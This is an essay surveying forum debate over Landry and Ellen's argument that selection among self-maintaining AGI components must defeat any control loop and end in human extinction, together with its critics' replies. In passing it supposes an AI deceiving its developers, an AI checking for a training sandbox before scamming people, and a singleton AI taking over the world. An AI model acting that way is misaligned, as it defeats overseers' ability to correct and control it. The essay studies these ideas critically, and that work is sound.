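# How LessWrong and the EA Forum received Landry and Ellen's argument that AGI cannot be kept safe

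## The argument that was put to the forums

Substrate-needs convergence is an argument about the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its proponents define as machinery that learns, works across many domains, and maintains and reproduces its own parts without human help. They hold that selection will favour whichever parts have effects that meet their own physical needs, until Earth is uninhabitable for humans. Selection here means that variants whose effects help them persist or multiply become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. The proponents conclude that nobody should build AGI. Forrest Landry developed the argument. From December 2022 Remmelt Ellen, and later Will Petillo, presented it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites where many people who work on AI safety publish and argue.

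On that conclusion, the three disagree with most of the field they were addressing, where researchers generally think alignment is very hard but may be solvable. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and effects match what humans want or need, and Ellen asked researchers to consider that this may be impossible.

### The authors and the forums

Landry is a writer and philosopher. Ellen calls him his mentor and credits him with all the technical reasoning. Ellen co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands but no longer counts himself part of that community. He coordinates projects on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field. Petillo recounts in Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo* that he worked as a semiconductor engineer and a video game programmer, among other jobs, before joining the campaign group PauseAI.

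Ellen posted on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on human rationality and the dangers of AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. AI is one of the movement's main concerns.

Readers of either site can vote a post or comment up or down, and the net score is its karma. In the table that jimrandomh and others wrote for LessWrong, an ordinary vote counts 1 point from a newcomer and 2 from a member whose contributions have earned 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, counts from 1 to 16 points. It is worth 6 points at 1,000 karma and 9 at 10,000, and the maximum requires 500,000. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page lists the same weights. One strong downvote from a member with 10,000 karma therefore cancels nine ordinary upvotes from newcomers,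 and a few established members can produce a low score as easily as a crowd can. Ellen's LessWrong account, Remmelt, had 1,426 karma in 2026, enough to give his strong vote 6 points. On LessWrong, readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which doesn't affect its karma.

### What Ellen means by control, AGI and safety

Ellen gave the forums his fullest version of the argument in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, posted on 2 June 2023. He begins with problems that able people pursued for decades or centuries before someone showed that they had no solution. Inventors tried to build perpetual motion machines, and David Hilbert spent thirty years trying to secure the foundations of mathematics. Hilbert was still declaring that mathematicians would succeed after Kurt Gödel had found the first incompleteness theorem. Ellen grants that flying machines and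 moon rockets also seemed impossible until people built them. He argues that researchers cannot tell from resolve alone whether AGI safety can be solved.

He proposes to settle it by reasoning, because a failed experiment with AGI might leave nobody alive to repeat it. His method is to define "control", "general AI" and "to stay safe", state the rules that any such physical system must obey, and then derive whether controlling AGI and staying safe contradict each other. The post gives the definitions and an informal version of the reasoning, but omits the formal proof, which Landry claimed to have completed.

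Control, for Ellen, is always a loop. An AGI that kept its effects on the world within safe limits would have to repeat five steps:

1. Detect inputs through sensors connected to the relevant parts of the environment, including its own hardware.
2. Model the environment from those inputs.
3. Simulate how effects would spread through the modelled environment.
4. Compare those effects with reference values that stand for human safety.
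5. Correct the effects by sending outputs to actuators, the devices that act on the physical world.

Ellen defines AGI as "self-sufficient learning machinery". This is narrower than most definitions because the system must be able to operate, maintain and therefore manufacture its own components without further contact with humans. By this definition GPT-4, the leading language model when he wrote, fell in a fuzzy gap between narrow and general AI. The definition is also broader than most, because a corporation or an economy that automated its entire chain of production would count as AGI even if nobody thought of it as a single mind. Ellen prefers "machinery" to "machine" because artificial parts can be swapped, added and networked over long distances, so he sees no stable boundary between one agent and many. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a later series of posts, likewise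 limits the theory to systems comprehensive enough to form self-sufficient machine ecosystems that persist over time, which excludes a chatbot in a data centre that human technicians keep running.

Ellen judges safety by outcomes, whatever the system may prefer. He wants a system that does not in fact cause everyone's death, which he distinguishes from one that optimises its outputs toward not killing people. For an AGI to stay safe, there would have to be an upper bound on the chance that it or any of its modified successors pushes the world outside the conditions that organic life requires. He sets aside the question of whose preferences an AGI should serve because he thinks survival comes first.

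### From worn-out parts to extinction

The argument starts from the premise that every physical component eventually wears out, so a system that maintains itself must also make replacements. An AGI would therefore have to run the mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines that supply its hardware. It would keep changing as it replaced parts and learned new code from its inputs, and new connections could alter what existing parts do. For this reason, Ellen treats AGI as a changing population of components.

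Those components affect their surroundings in far more ways than the control loop can follow. The signals available for steering are, in his account, a tiny subset of all the physical signals that spread through the environment, and there are limits at every step of the loop:

- Local sensors pick up only some of the effects scattered across a wide environment, and noise blurs those they do pick up.
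- A model inside the machinery has to leave out much of a more complex world outside, and it cannot contain code that the machinery has yet to learn from inputs it has yet to receive.
- Simulations break down where tiny disturbances grow into large ones, as they do in chaotic systems, and they may run slower than the events they are meant to track.
- Comparison requires some way of weighing unlike effects against one another.
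- Correction comes after a delay, through actuators that work locally on effects that have already spread.

Ellen poses most of these as questions for academics, but says that dozens of known impossibility results seem to apply. He adds that the gaps compound, because the loop corrects an effect only if every step catches it. As a made-up example, if each of the five steps handled 90 per cent of the effects that reached it, the whole loop would correct about 59 per cent.

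Landry had made the same case on The Jim Rutt Show in March 2023 (*Transcript of EP 181*). He argued that there are barriers at each stage, some from physics and others from mathematics, and that any one of them would be enough to defeat the effort to make AI safe. One of his examples is Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that rules out any general procedure for always deciding correctly whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way. The theorem therefore rules out a virus scanner that never makes a mistake and, Landry argues, a test that could determine whether any given AI is aligned.

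Ellen does not deny that an AGI could control a lot. He writes that any method of control is incomplete, and that what matters is whether more control is possible than is necessary. Local control by the user may be enough for an ordinary product, but a technology that spreads and multiplies by itself across the planet would need comprehensive, automatic control, which he argues cannot be achieved.

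Selection then acts on the effects that the loop fails to correct, because some of them happen to feed back into the upkeep or copying of the parts that caused them. Suppose that a piece of learned code, as an unnoticed side effect, steers more electricity and spare parts toward the hardware it runs on. That code will tend to stay in service and spread, even though nothing in the system planned this. Ellen argues that over many rounds of repair and replacement, the whole population shifts toward parts whose effects create the conditions they need.

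Ellen uses the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* to show that something tiny can redirect something far more capable. It makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so cats eat them and the parasite reaches its next host. He acknowledges that the comparison fails in one respect, because variants inside an AGI need not harm their host and may help other components multiply too. In evolutionary terms, the burden on the host would be the safety constraints that humans had built in, because these hold back the machinery's growth for someone else's benefit. He expects selection to remove these constraints, which he compares to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. He thinks error correction would not prevent this, because it removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the undetectable ones to grow.

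None of this would threaten people if machines and humans thrived in the same conditions. Ellen gives the example of computer chips, which manufacturers have to make by melting silicon at more than 1,400 °C, but which compute best at very low temperatures. A human body would burn at the first temperature, and its cells would freeze and rupture at the second. People always need to be close to room temperature because their bodies depend on continuous chemical reactions. Hardware works because it hardly reacts under ordinary conditions. That stability lets manufacturers standardise it, so the same code runs the same way on parts from different factories. It also lets hardware tolerate a much wider range of environments than human bodies can.

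Temperature is only an illustration, and Ellen warns that it can mislead because engineers can measure and control it locally. The argument depends mainly on the innumerable other conditions that the components would need and that no built-in method could track. He holds that the conditions artificial components need mostly do not overlap with those organic life needs. In his view, as the machinery's effects converge on the conditions it needs, the planet moves outside the range in which humans can survive.

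### Planning and selection

Readers of both forums already knew about instrumental convergence, the claim that planners with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and computing power. For example, an AGI might plan to build more computers so that it could simulate the future more accurately and reach whatever goal it had. Ellen describes this as internal optimisation for explicit goals, and describes substrate-needs convergence as external selection for implicit needs. In substrate-needs convergence, the system's surroundings select its effects, including effects it did not plan.

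Ellen therefore thinks the argument holds even for an AGI that starts out aligned. Good goals might remove the danger if it lay only in planning, but a system with good goals still has to observe the results of its actions, compare them with those goals and make corrections. He therefore treats every method of alignment as a control loop, with the limits of a control loop. He told a reader in a reply under *The convergent dynamic we missed*, an excerpt from the longer post that he published in December 2023, that even an aligned AGI could not control the evolutionary feedback well enough to stay aligned. Petillo wrote in a 2024 summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, that the same outcome follows for an AGI "regardless of its initially engineered values".

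### Two claims and an estimate

Ellen draws two conclusions. The weaker one, which he calls uncontainability, is that nobody can give a sound statistical guarantee that the long-term risk of AGI killing all humans will stay below some reasonable percentage X. The stronger one, convergence, is that as long as AGI persists in some form, the chance that it causes human extinction inevitably tends to certainty.

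Let p(t) be the probability that a persisting AGI has caused human extinction by time t. The stronger claim is that p(t) approaches 1 as t grows. The weaker claim is only that nobody could establish that p(t) will stay below X, which leaves its true value open. The stronger claim implies the weaker one for every X below 100 per cent, but not the reverse, because a risk that nobody can bound might still be small. Limits on control would be enough to establish the weaker claim, uncontainability, but the stronger claim, convergence, also needs the steps about selection and incompatible needs.

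Ellen considers the weaker claim enough to decide whether to build AGI. He appeals to the precautionary principle, reasoning that there are many more ways to break the society and ecosystem people depend on than to support them. He knew of three AI safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, who had written about forms of impossibility, and all three had argued about uncontainability.

Formally, "long term" means infinite time, but Ellen says the relevant period in practice is decades to centuries. He reports Landry's estimate that selection among the components of an AGI would cause ecosystem-wide extinction in less than 500 years. By comparison, carbon-based life took about 3.7 billion years from its origin to produce a species that began to cause a mass extinction.

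Ellen gives reasons for the difference in speed but no calculation to support the figure. The first living things had to start from scratch, while machine components could use software and infrastructure that already worked. Standardised hardware lets code spread with very little movement of matter, which Ellen compares to how fast ideas spread through a society. Factories could reproduce hardware in days to months, while humans need decades to raise a new generation. The last reason, which he calls the terraforming gap, is that Earth's current conditions are much further from what self-sufficient machinery needs than from what carbon-based life needs, so the machinery would have far more of the planet to change.

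## First reactions to the writing and the claim of proof, 2022 to 2023

In December 2022 Ellen published a post against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's internal computations into parts that people can understand. One hope is that this research could expose an AI planning to deceive its developers. The post consists mostly of messages Ellen had sent a friend the month before. The friend had suggested that researchers might one day understand AI systems better than the human brain, since neuroscience is harder. Ellen replied that interpretability was a "non-starter". He wrote that safety depends on how a system's changing internals affect the world around it, and that someone who inspects only the internals will miss most of those effects.

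Ellen listed fourteen limits. Several repeat the limits of the control loop, such as imprecise sensors, delayed corrections and chaotic effects. Others concern code and neural networks. For example, one piece of a network can serve several functions, and many pieces of code can approximate the same function. Ellen also argued that when engineers correct the misalignments they can detect, they select for the ones they can't detect. He compared a network's parts to the liver. A school student learns that the liver filters toxins, but a specialist learns of so many functions, each dependent on context, that nobody could capture them all. When the friend asked whether interpretability would at least help, Ellen said it would help with narrow AI.

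### Insufficient or useless

A commenter on LessWrong replied that someone could equally call antibiotics a non-starter because many infections aren't bacterial, which would persuade nobody who considered bacterial infections a major risk. The commenter added that a method can contribute to long-term safety without solving every problem.

The objection succeeds against the fourteen limits. At most, they show that interpretability cannot prevent every lethal misalignment, which was how Ellen summarised his own case, and an insufficient method may still be useful. His conclusion that interpretability contributes nothing in the long term also depends on the claim that a persisting AGI ends in human extinction whatever anyone detects. If that were true, catching a deceptive AI would only delay extinction. But that claim is the conclusion of Landry's whole argument, and limits on inspection don't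 establish it by themselves.

Another commenter thought that the reasoning proved far too much, because at least six of the fourteen limits apply to any computer program with inputs and outputs, and it is implausible that nobody can usefully understand any program. This objection also counts against the claim that interpretability is useless, but it is weaker against the claim that interpretability is insufficient. Programmers can understand ordinary software well enough to use it without being able to bound all its effects on the world forever.

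A third reader suggested that interpretability might answer coarser questions, such as whether an AI intends to kill everyone, or whether it is checking if it is still in a training sandbox before it tries to scam people. The reader thought this was too optimistic but couldn't see how Ellen's arguments ruled it out. Ellen replied that these were about the most straightforward misalignments anyone could wish to detect. He then listed conditions that a threat would have to meet before inspectors could reliably catch and correct it. For example, the AGI's code would have to represent the threat explicitly, and the threat could not depend on chaotic interactions with the environment. The threat also could not come from a self-modifying AGI, because Ellen held that its long-term effects are unpredictable in almost every respect that matters for safety. This last condition excludes every AGI as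 he defines the term, so a reader who doubted that such systems are unpredictable had no new reason to believe that they are.

Some readers of the EA Forum copy were more sympathetic. One commenter, whose own post on the subject Ellen had praised, strongly agreed that interpretability was very unlikely to contribute to long-term safety, though this was a weaker judgement than Ellen's. The commenter also regretted that so many talented people were working on interpretability.

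### Seven summaries and a request for patience

Also in December 2022, Ellen published "Presumptive Listening", a post about how hard it was to get a hearing for Landry's work. He recalled that he had disliked the ambiguous prose and Landry's confidence when he first read one of Landry's drafts sixteen months earlier, but that some points had stuck with him. A mutual contact, who also had doubts, eventually encouraged him to summarise the arguments for LessWrong.

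In a three-hour call, Landry offered to prepare Ellen for common counter-arguments so that Ellen could convince others. Ellen said that he first had to find out whether the arguments made sense. He found some of Landry's answers clear, but others sounded like "word salad", with terms that seemed to be defined by reference to one another. Landry dismissed many of his follow-up questions as tangents. Ellen later concluded that the definitions were sensible and had seemed strange only because they were unfamiliar.

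He told readers they would not get a short, precise and intuitive summary. He had tried to write seven, and each had needed long one-on-one explanations before even a few patient people could follow it. So he advised readers to spend months on the arguments, as he had.

Ellen's story shows that a sceptical reader can be persuaded after long study. It does little to help other readers decide whether to begin, because an obscure argument takes months to work through whether it is sound or confused. It is also unknown what people who give up early would have concluded. A busy researcher would reasonably want some evidence beforehand that the argument is worth months of study, such as one precise step that could be checked on its own.

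### Christiano looks for the argument

Ellen had attributed the poor reception to blindspots in the community. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, commented under the post that he had read Landry's writing only lightly and did not intend to engage deeply, because he thought the entire scientific community would probably consider it "crankery". He allowed that the blindspot might then belong to science as a whole, but in either case he thought the next step was a clearer explanation.

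Christiano followed Ellen's links for the claim that AI safety is impossible to an essay by Landry about Galois theory and the risk of extinction. In it, Landry writes that it is "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI is "100% impossible" with any present or future technology. Christiano said this sounded crazy from the start. He said people rarely claim that much certainty without a very clear argument, and that he would call the wording exaggerated even for perpetual motion machines, whose impossibility is supported by many years of normal science.

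Landry also writes of "our proof", and says its technique resembles Galois theory, with some aspects of Gödel's theorem. Galois theory explains, among other things, why no formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve every equation of the fifth degree. Christiano knew this mathematics and said he was very interested in seeing a similar argument about alignment. But he said that cranks often write sentences like Landry's, and that a real proof would be among the most impressive feats of formalisation ever. He therefore thought it unlikely that Landry had one, and he considered it a red flag that Landry called an informal argument a proof.

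When Christiano looked for the argument, he found that Landry kept alluding to limits on what anyone can model or predict, without explaining what the limits were or how to become confident in them. Landry called physics, mathematics and computer science a "formal IM triple" and labelled them "immanent", "omniscient" and "transcendent". Christiano could not find a definition of an IM triple in the essay or through Google, and he doubted that one would make the impossibility result easier to see. He also doubted Landry's claim that a general AI must by its nature be able to modify itself.

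In his most mathematical passage, Landry appeals to the halting problem and Rice's theorem. Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landry describes an AGI's learning process as "effectively arbitrary", and infers that nobody can decide whether its builders have fully defined its intentions. Christiano replied that these results were "at best an allegory" for the argument and that the problems people care about in AI safety obviously aren't undecidable. He is right that the theorems don't transfer so easily, because they only rule out a method that works for every program. People can still prove facts about a particular program, or design one whose behaviour is easy to verify. Landry would have to show that an AGI's learning could not be restricted in this way, but he assumes this when he calls that learning "arbitrary".

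Christiano then compared creating an AI to having a child. He said the long-term effects of an AI are hard to analyse because it can change its environment in complicated ways, but the same is true of a child, and there are socially acceptable ways to have one. He couldn't find the steps in Landry's essay that would distinguish the two cases.

Finally, Christiano criticized Landry's remark that male engineers are driven to attempt whatever others call impossible, each wanting to be right when everyone else is wrong. He thought this showed a lack of self-awareness, because Landry himself was saying that everyone else was wrong. He acknowledged that this did not affect whether the arguments were correct.

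### Slider on rigour

The first defence came from a LessWrong user called Slider, who had recently stopped treating the word "proof" as a sign of crankery because ordinary people also use it loosely when discussing a subject. Christiano agreed that people often say "proof" when they mean an argument they expect someone could turn into one. But he denied that Landry's essay was even that, and said nobody should call it a proof when talking to a mathematician or computer scientist.

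Slider answered that this felt like an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a strict standard applied to one side only. Mathematicians announce results to each other with similar confidence, and Slider thought Landry's claim was no different in kind from the statement that nobody can trisect an arbitrary angle with compass and ruler. Slider also thought that writers had some licence to be unclear when the inferential distance was great, meaning that many unfamiliar steps lay between what their readers accepted and what they concluded, but that readers could fairly treat such a writer as a nutjob until the distance closed.

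The trisection example works against Slider, because the proof is short enough to sketch. Every step with compass and ruler amounts to solving an equation of degree one or two. The degree of a number is the lowest degree of any equation with whole-number coefficients that it satisfies, so any length the tools can produce from a unit length has a degree that is a power of two. Trisecting a 60° angle would require constructing cos 20°, which satisfies 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0 and no such equation of lower degree. Its degree is therefore three, which is not a power of two.

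A similar proof about AGI would need to describe the available engineering methods exactly, identify a property that every combination of them preserves, and show that no safe AGI has that property. In the passages Christiano quoted, Landry describes the methods broadly, as engineering based on causation that mathematics and computer science can model, and asserts that they cannot achieve AI safety, but he doesn't identify a preserved property. Christiano asked Landry for what anyone would expect of a claimed impossibility proof.

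### Conservation laws, a deliberate filter and Gödel

Ellen posted a long reply that included passages by Landry. Landry argued that conservation laws make perpetual motion impossible, and that these laws are instances of symmetry. He said logic also rests on symmetry, because each step in a proof preserves truth as a mirror preserves shape. He took Christiano to have rejected conservation of energy, and with it the basis for knowing anything.

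Christiano had questioned only the stated degree of certainty. He later said that being 100 per cent certain about perpetual motion would be a forgivable exaggeration. Landry also wrongly claimed that every permitted inference has a permitted inverse. For example, every number divisible by four is even, but six is even and is not divisible by four. Even if conservation laws make perpetual motion certainly impossible, they do not determine whether AGI can be safe. To prove that it cannot, Landry would need to derive that conclusion from a comparably well-established law about AGI.

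Ellen put the point more carefully, distinguishing certainty within a model from certainty that the model is true. A perpetual motion machine is impossible given conservation of energy, just as 2 + 2 = 5 is impossible given the axioms of arithmetic. He agreed that a theorem about AGI would have to rest on sound premises about the physical world. This is a reasonable use of "100 per cent", but it makes only the inference certain. The conclusion about real machines is only as certain as the premises, and a reader still needs to see both the premises and the steps.

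Landry also said he had chosen the "100% impossible" wording deliberately. He compared it to spice, which he said people in ancient times ate largely to get rid of gut parasites. He expected the phrase to provoke readers who cared more about social signalling than rigorous reasoning, which would help him identify them. This is a very poor test, because readers who care about rigour also have good reason to object to extreme certainty offered without a derivation. The wording also undermined Ellen's request for patience, since it was meant to put some readers off.

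Landry added that the person who had called his work crankery was engaging in crankery himself. Landry argued that once someone rejects a single known truth, everyone can ignore whatever that person says afterwards. A good reason not to adopt this rule is that it would also justify dismissing Landry's own work for his mistake about inverse inferences.

Ellen compared Christiano's judgement to that of a researcher in Hilbert's field who, shown only an outline of Gödel's method and a startling conclusion, could have called Gödel a crank for not supplying the proof at once. Landry added that Gödel had to invent a new language for his proof, and that few people today would have the patience to review it. They are right that a quick reading can miss an important result, but Gödel published his proof in 1931, and other logicians could check it line by line. Ellen's paraphrase of the theorem, that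 no formal system can be both consistent and complete, was also too broad, since some simple systems are both. The theorem covers consistent systems that can express enough arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list, and logicians know these conditions because Gödel wrote out the derivation.

Ellen replied to the comparison with a child by saying that an AGI's artificial parts would need conditions that humans cannot survive. A child needs what other humans need, and stops growing at adult size. This distinguishes the two cases, and it is the most useful part of the exchange because it shows that limits on prediction, which also apply to children, are not enough to support the argument. The argument also depends on the claims that machinery and people have incompatible needs and that selection will favour the machinery's needs.

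Ellen's reply, which included passages by Landry, contained no derivation. Christiano told Ellen that if an explicit proof existed elsewhere, it would help to link to it. When Ellen set out the argument at length in a June 2023 post, he again left out the formal proof.

### Who has to prove what

Ellen thought Christiano was asking the wrong side for proof. Christiano had once written about his own research that "it feels to me like it should be possible" to avoid egregious misalignment, and Ellen asked whether "it feels" excused him from giving a basis for the claim. Ellen said that Landry had spent fifteen years on the question and written hundreds of pages, but that most of the dozens of AI safety people he and Landry had spoken to one-on-one were immediately sceptical and then found reasons to stop reading. Yet the community, he said, accepted at face value that safe AGI was possible.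 He cited the precautionary principle and argued that anyone who builds AGI, or lends credibility to those who do, should have to show that humans will almost certainly survive it.

Ellen has a point about the double standard. A researcher who says that alignment feels possible needs less evidence than one who says it is certainly impossible, because the claim is much weaker. But a feeling of possibility would be a poor reason to build a machine that might kill everyone, and Ellen can fairly ask developers for more. However, he cannot use their failure to answer as evidence for Landry's conclusion. If nobody can show that AGI would be safe, that may be reason enough not to build it, but Landry and Ellen still have to support their claim that safety is impossible.

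Ellen also suggested that proving humans cannot survive would be much easier than proving they will, but he did not show why. Although a proof of safety has to cover nearly every course events could take, a proof of certain extinction has to cover all of them.

Two years later, Remmelt Ellen (2025) asked both forums directly in *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?* He wrote that researchers typically made this claim in a single confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. They would say that humans can align with other humans, that language models already do much of what people want, or that engineers had solved other problems that once seemed impossible. He considered the claim crucial because the alignment community would not be viable if it were false, and he asked people who had made it to define each term.

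Two LessWrong users answered. One, quila, took "possible in principle" to mean that a solution exists in the space of mathematical possibilities, whether or not humans can find it. When Ellen asked for clarification, quila added that the solution had to be something that could run on a computer in the physical world. The other, Satron, took the phrase to mean that alignment is solved in at least one logically possible world, even if nobody can reach that world from here. Satron wrote that alignment would still be solvable in principle even if solving it had required Abraham Lincoln to survive 1865. Satron also pointed out that one article had found six meanings of "alignment", and recommended asking speakers which one they meant.

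Neither Satron nor Quila argued that alignment is solvable, though Ellen had asked only for definitions. Satron's definition is so weak that Landry and Ellen could accept it without conceding anything, since their argument is about machinery that people might actually build. Quila's is closer to the dispute because it requires a solution that could run in this world. But a program that can run on a physical computer might fail to keep an AGI safe over centuries of repair and replacement.

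On the EA Forum the only answer was Ellen's own, which he also posted on LessWrong. He defined alignment as, at a minimum, controlling an AGI's changing components so that they do not cause human extinction, with a probability guaranteed to be above some high floor. He again defined control as the five-step feedback loop. Under these definitions, an AGI that never harmed anyone would count as aligned only if a control loop kept it safe and someone could guarantee that safety in advance. Limits on the loop would then be enough to make alignment unsolvable, even if extinction were unlikely. A researcher who says that alignment is solvable in principle may mean only that a safe AGI could exist, which Ellen's definitions do not rule out.

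## Must selection defeat control? The dispute from 2023 onwards

When Ellen posted *The Control Problem* in June 2023, readers could finally respond to the steps of the argument. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter, questioned him over several rounds. Porter accepted that machines and living things need different conditions, and that this difference puts pressure on what machines do in the long run. He thought this ecological view of AI was valuable because it extends beyond the goals of particular systems. But he denied that control must fail under this pressure, and he thought that claiming to have shown the control problem is unsolvable weakened the case.

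### Space, toddlers and sacred cows

Porter asked why machines would have to ruin Earth when they had the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replied that this was like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. A population of components has no way to make such a decision, he said, and because leaving takes more resources, selection would favour components that stayed. This is a good answer to the idea that machines would leave Earth on their own, but it is weaker for machines built with friendly values, which might be able to coordinate in ways that an invasive species can't.

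Porter also suggested that machines and living things might form a symbiosis, as different organisms have done. Ellen answered that every past case involved two organic lifeforms, and that a self-sufficient AGI would no longer need to exchange anything with humans. These points make symbiosis less likely but don't rule it out.

Porter then asked why parents can toilet-train an infant if nobody could convince a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen replied that infants depend on adults, and that evolution has favoured children who listen to them. Using a toilet also benefits the child and its family by preventing disease, and a child who refuses only dirties a floor. An AGI, he argued, would not depend on humans, would lose resources by leaving Earth, and could keep expanding. Even if most of the machinery left, Ellen expected some to stay, and he thought a few more decades of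 this would end human civilisation.

Porter replied that alignment research aims to give AIs by design what children got from evolution. He pointed out that people often resist dangerous incentives, and that societies can do so for generations. He supposed that most domesticated species would turn feral within a few generations in the wild, but thought a superhuman AI might be robust enough that nobody would expect a failure even over geological time. Ellen agreed about the aim of alignment research but doubted that engineers could build in constraints that would still hold after the machinery had learned new code and replaced its hardware.

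Ellen also objected to the word "incentives". Small dinosaurs had no incentive to turn hair-like projections into feathers, he said, and evolution wasn't working toward a goal. The word matters because an agent can resist an incentive it notices, but not an effect it is unaware of. However, an AGI could look for such effects once someone had described the danger to it.

Porter next cited India's Hindu majority, which has never accepted eating cows, as an example of a more intelligent species successfully restraining itself. Another commenter suggested an economic explanation, that a family with too little land to graze a cow can still own one if the cow is allowed to wander. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, that cows and humans need nearly the same conditions, and that each benefits from the other. He added that restraint among self-sufficient machines would have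 to be almost universal to prevent human extinction.

That last claim depends on whether the restrained machines could stop the others. Human societies don't need every member to obey the law, because the people who obey it can stop many of those who don't. If restrained machines held most of the resources, they might likewise find and shut down the dangerous ones. Ellen would need to show that those machines could escape.

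Ellen then declined to answer any more counterexamples. He said that in dozens of conversations about substrate-needs convergence, almost nobody who jumped between quick counterarguments had been willing to study the actual argument. He had earlier compared such readers to colleagues who wipe some of a mathematician's axioms off a chalkboard and write in their own. The comparison was unfair to Porter, because Ellen's post left out the formal reasoning, so Porter had no complete derivation to alter. Ellen was right that toddlers and Hindus are not self-sufficient learning machinery, so they can't refute a claim about it. But they do refute the general principle that a lasting pressure must eventually win, so he needs premises specific to AGI.

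Another LessWrong reader argued that humans prove alignment is possible, because human minds can represent values such as happiness and act on them robustly. Others replied that people can't modify themselves as an AGI could, that they tolerate cruelty to animals they don't see, and that new experiences can reverse their values. Humans are good evidence that a mind can hold human values, but much weaker evidence that machinery could keep those values through centuries of replacing its own parts.

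### The fundamental inequality

Porter said Ellen's considerations showed, at best, that safe AI was unsolvable in practice, not that it was logically impossible. He added that someone arguing for a ban could still use them to call AI unwise and hubristic. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also justify doing everything possible to restrict corporate AI development. But he still held that safe AI was logically impossible, and Porter later tried to state that claim exactly. In Porter's version, evolutionary feedback necessarily overwhelms any control system that maintains and produces itself, and no self-modifying learning system can guarantee anything about its future decisions.

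Ellen called this a "great paraphrase". Porter said he still couldn't see an argument for impossibility. He was sure that someone could describe toy worlds in which both statements were false, and asked what feature of the real world would make the problem intractable for every possible mind, however good its control theory. One such toy world might have a few kinds of part, one factory, and an inspector who can check every part completely. Control could succeed there indefinitely. The two statements are therefore not truths of logic and need support from facts about physics and engineering, though control might still be impossible on Earth.

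Ellen answered with what he called a "fundamental inequality". He wrote that control and evolution both work through feedback, but evolution works across a much larger space of effects. A control loop reaches only what it can sense, compute and correct, while selection can act on any physical effect that helps its source persist or multiply. As a system gains components, he added, it can control a smaller share of its own effects. He concluded that no amount of intelligence would let the system intervene in more than a tiny part of the possible feedback.

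A reader of the exchange wrote to Ellen that Porter's comments had cleared up a lot of confusion. The reader thought Ellen had asserted, more than proved, that evolutionary pressures would overwhelm control. Ellen reported this criticism in the thread and explained the inequality at greater length. He said that anyone who disagreed would first have to show that the machinery's own hardware could model, simulate and evaluate the selection acting on it.

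The reader was right, because control that reaches only a tiny share of all effects may still reach the ones that matter. A dam holds back a lake while controlling almost none of the motions of individual water molecules. Ellen needs the narrower claim that some effects escape control, help their components spread, and grow until they kill everyone. Comparing the sizes of two spaces doesn't establish this. Ellen's demand for a model of the selection is also too strict, because a controller might limit which parts can be copied without predicting everything they do.

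In another LessWrong thread, a commenter interested in working on substrate-needs convergence proposed asking when selection could arise. Selection requires variation, the commenter wrote, and engineers can make copying errors as rare as they like. A simple method is to store three copies of each bit and take a majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and more copies reduce this further. This is a good answer to variation from copying errors, but an AGI that learns also gets new code from its inputs, and error correction would preserve harmful new code as accurately as any other code.

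Controllers could also let variants arise and remove enough of them to stop their spread. Suppose the number of copies of a harmful variant grows by 10% in each round of replacement, and inspectors then remove a fraction d of them. Each round multiplies the number of copies by 1.1 × (1 − d), which is below 1 whenever d is more than about 9.1%. Incomplete control can therefore be enough, since inspectors could miss nine copies out of ten and still drive the variant toward extinction.

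For the undetectable variants that worry Ellen, d is zero, but such a variant would have to remain undetectable while it made the planet uninhabitable. The conditions Ellen listed for Porter were extreme temperatures, low oxygen and water, and toxic chemicals, all of which instruments can measure. Ellen has a better case on correction, since detecting a harm doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. He asked why people can't instruct everyone to stop contributing to climate change the way they can teach an infant to use a toilet. But people's failure to coordinate so far doesn't show that every possible system must fail.

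In *The Control Problem*, Ellen had anticipated another objection, that deliberate engineering would beat evolution because evolution is slow. He traced this view to Yudkowsky's essays on evolution, which he said overlooked some of the reasons he gave for Landry's short timescale and how closely an AGI would link learning and selection. These are good reasons to expect selection to work faster among machines than among animals. But standardised hardware that lets a harmful variant spread quickly also lets a repair spread quickly, so Ellen still has to show that selection would outpace control.

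### Aligned successors and an aligned singleton

Another LessWrong commenter hoped to align an AI well enough that the outcome would still be good after humans lost control of it. Ellen asked for an alignment method that worked without a feedback loop. The commenter suggested giving the AI a mathematically specified goal that would keep its meaning as the AI's understanding of the world changed. The commenter was partly hoping that the world has natural abstractions, concepts that any sufficiently capable mind would come to use.

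Ellen replied that a stable goal would not be enough, because the details that a concept leaves out can have large effects later. A circle, for example, is a useful concept for a wheel, but no actual wheel is a perfect circle. The commenter thought that a capable, aligned AI could take over the work of keeping its successors aligned, and would do it better than humans. Ellen correctly replied that being better than humans doesn't make an AI good enough to keep everyone alive. The commenter said that AIs would be competent at error correction, and Ellen asked how anyone could know that this would be sufficient, but neither had evidence that settled the matter.

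On the EA Forum, Tamsin Leake, who was working on formal alignment plans, went further. Leake expected one AI to become a singleton, an agent powerful enough to decide what happens in the world without a rival. An aligned singleton, in Leake's view, would recognise that serving its own physical needs could kill humanity and would choose to do something else. Leake argued that the point of powerful aligned agents is that they steer the world deliberately and don't leave it to selection. The argument assumes that an AI can be aligned enough to want to prevent the disaster and intelligent enough to succeed, and that people can build such an AI before it causes irreversible damage.

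Leake also denied that alignment always requires a feedback loop. A first AI could take a single action: designing a second AI with enough error correction that its copies would be "corrupted approximately 0 times until heat death", meaning until the universe runs out of usable energy. The second AI would then take over the world and steer it.

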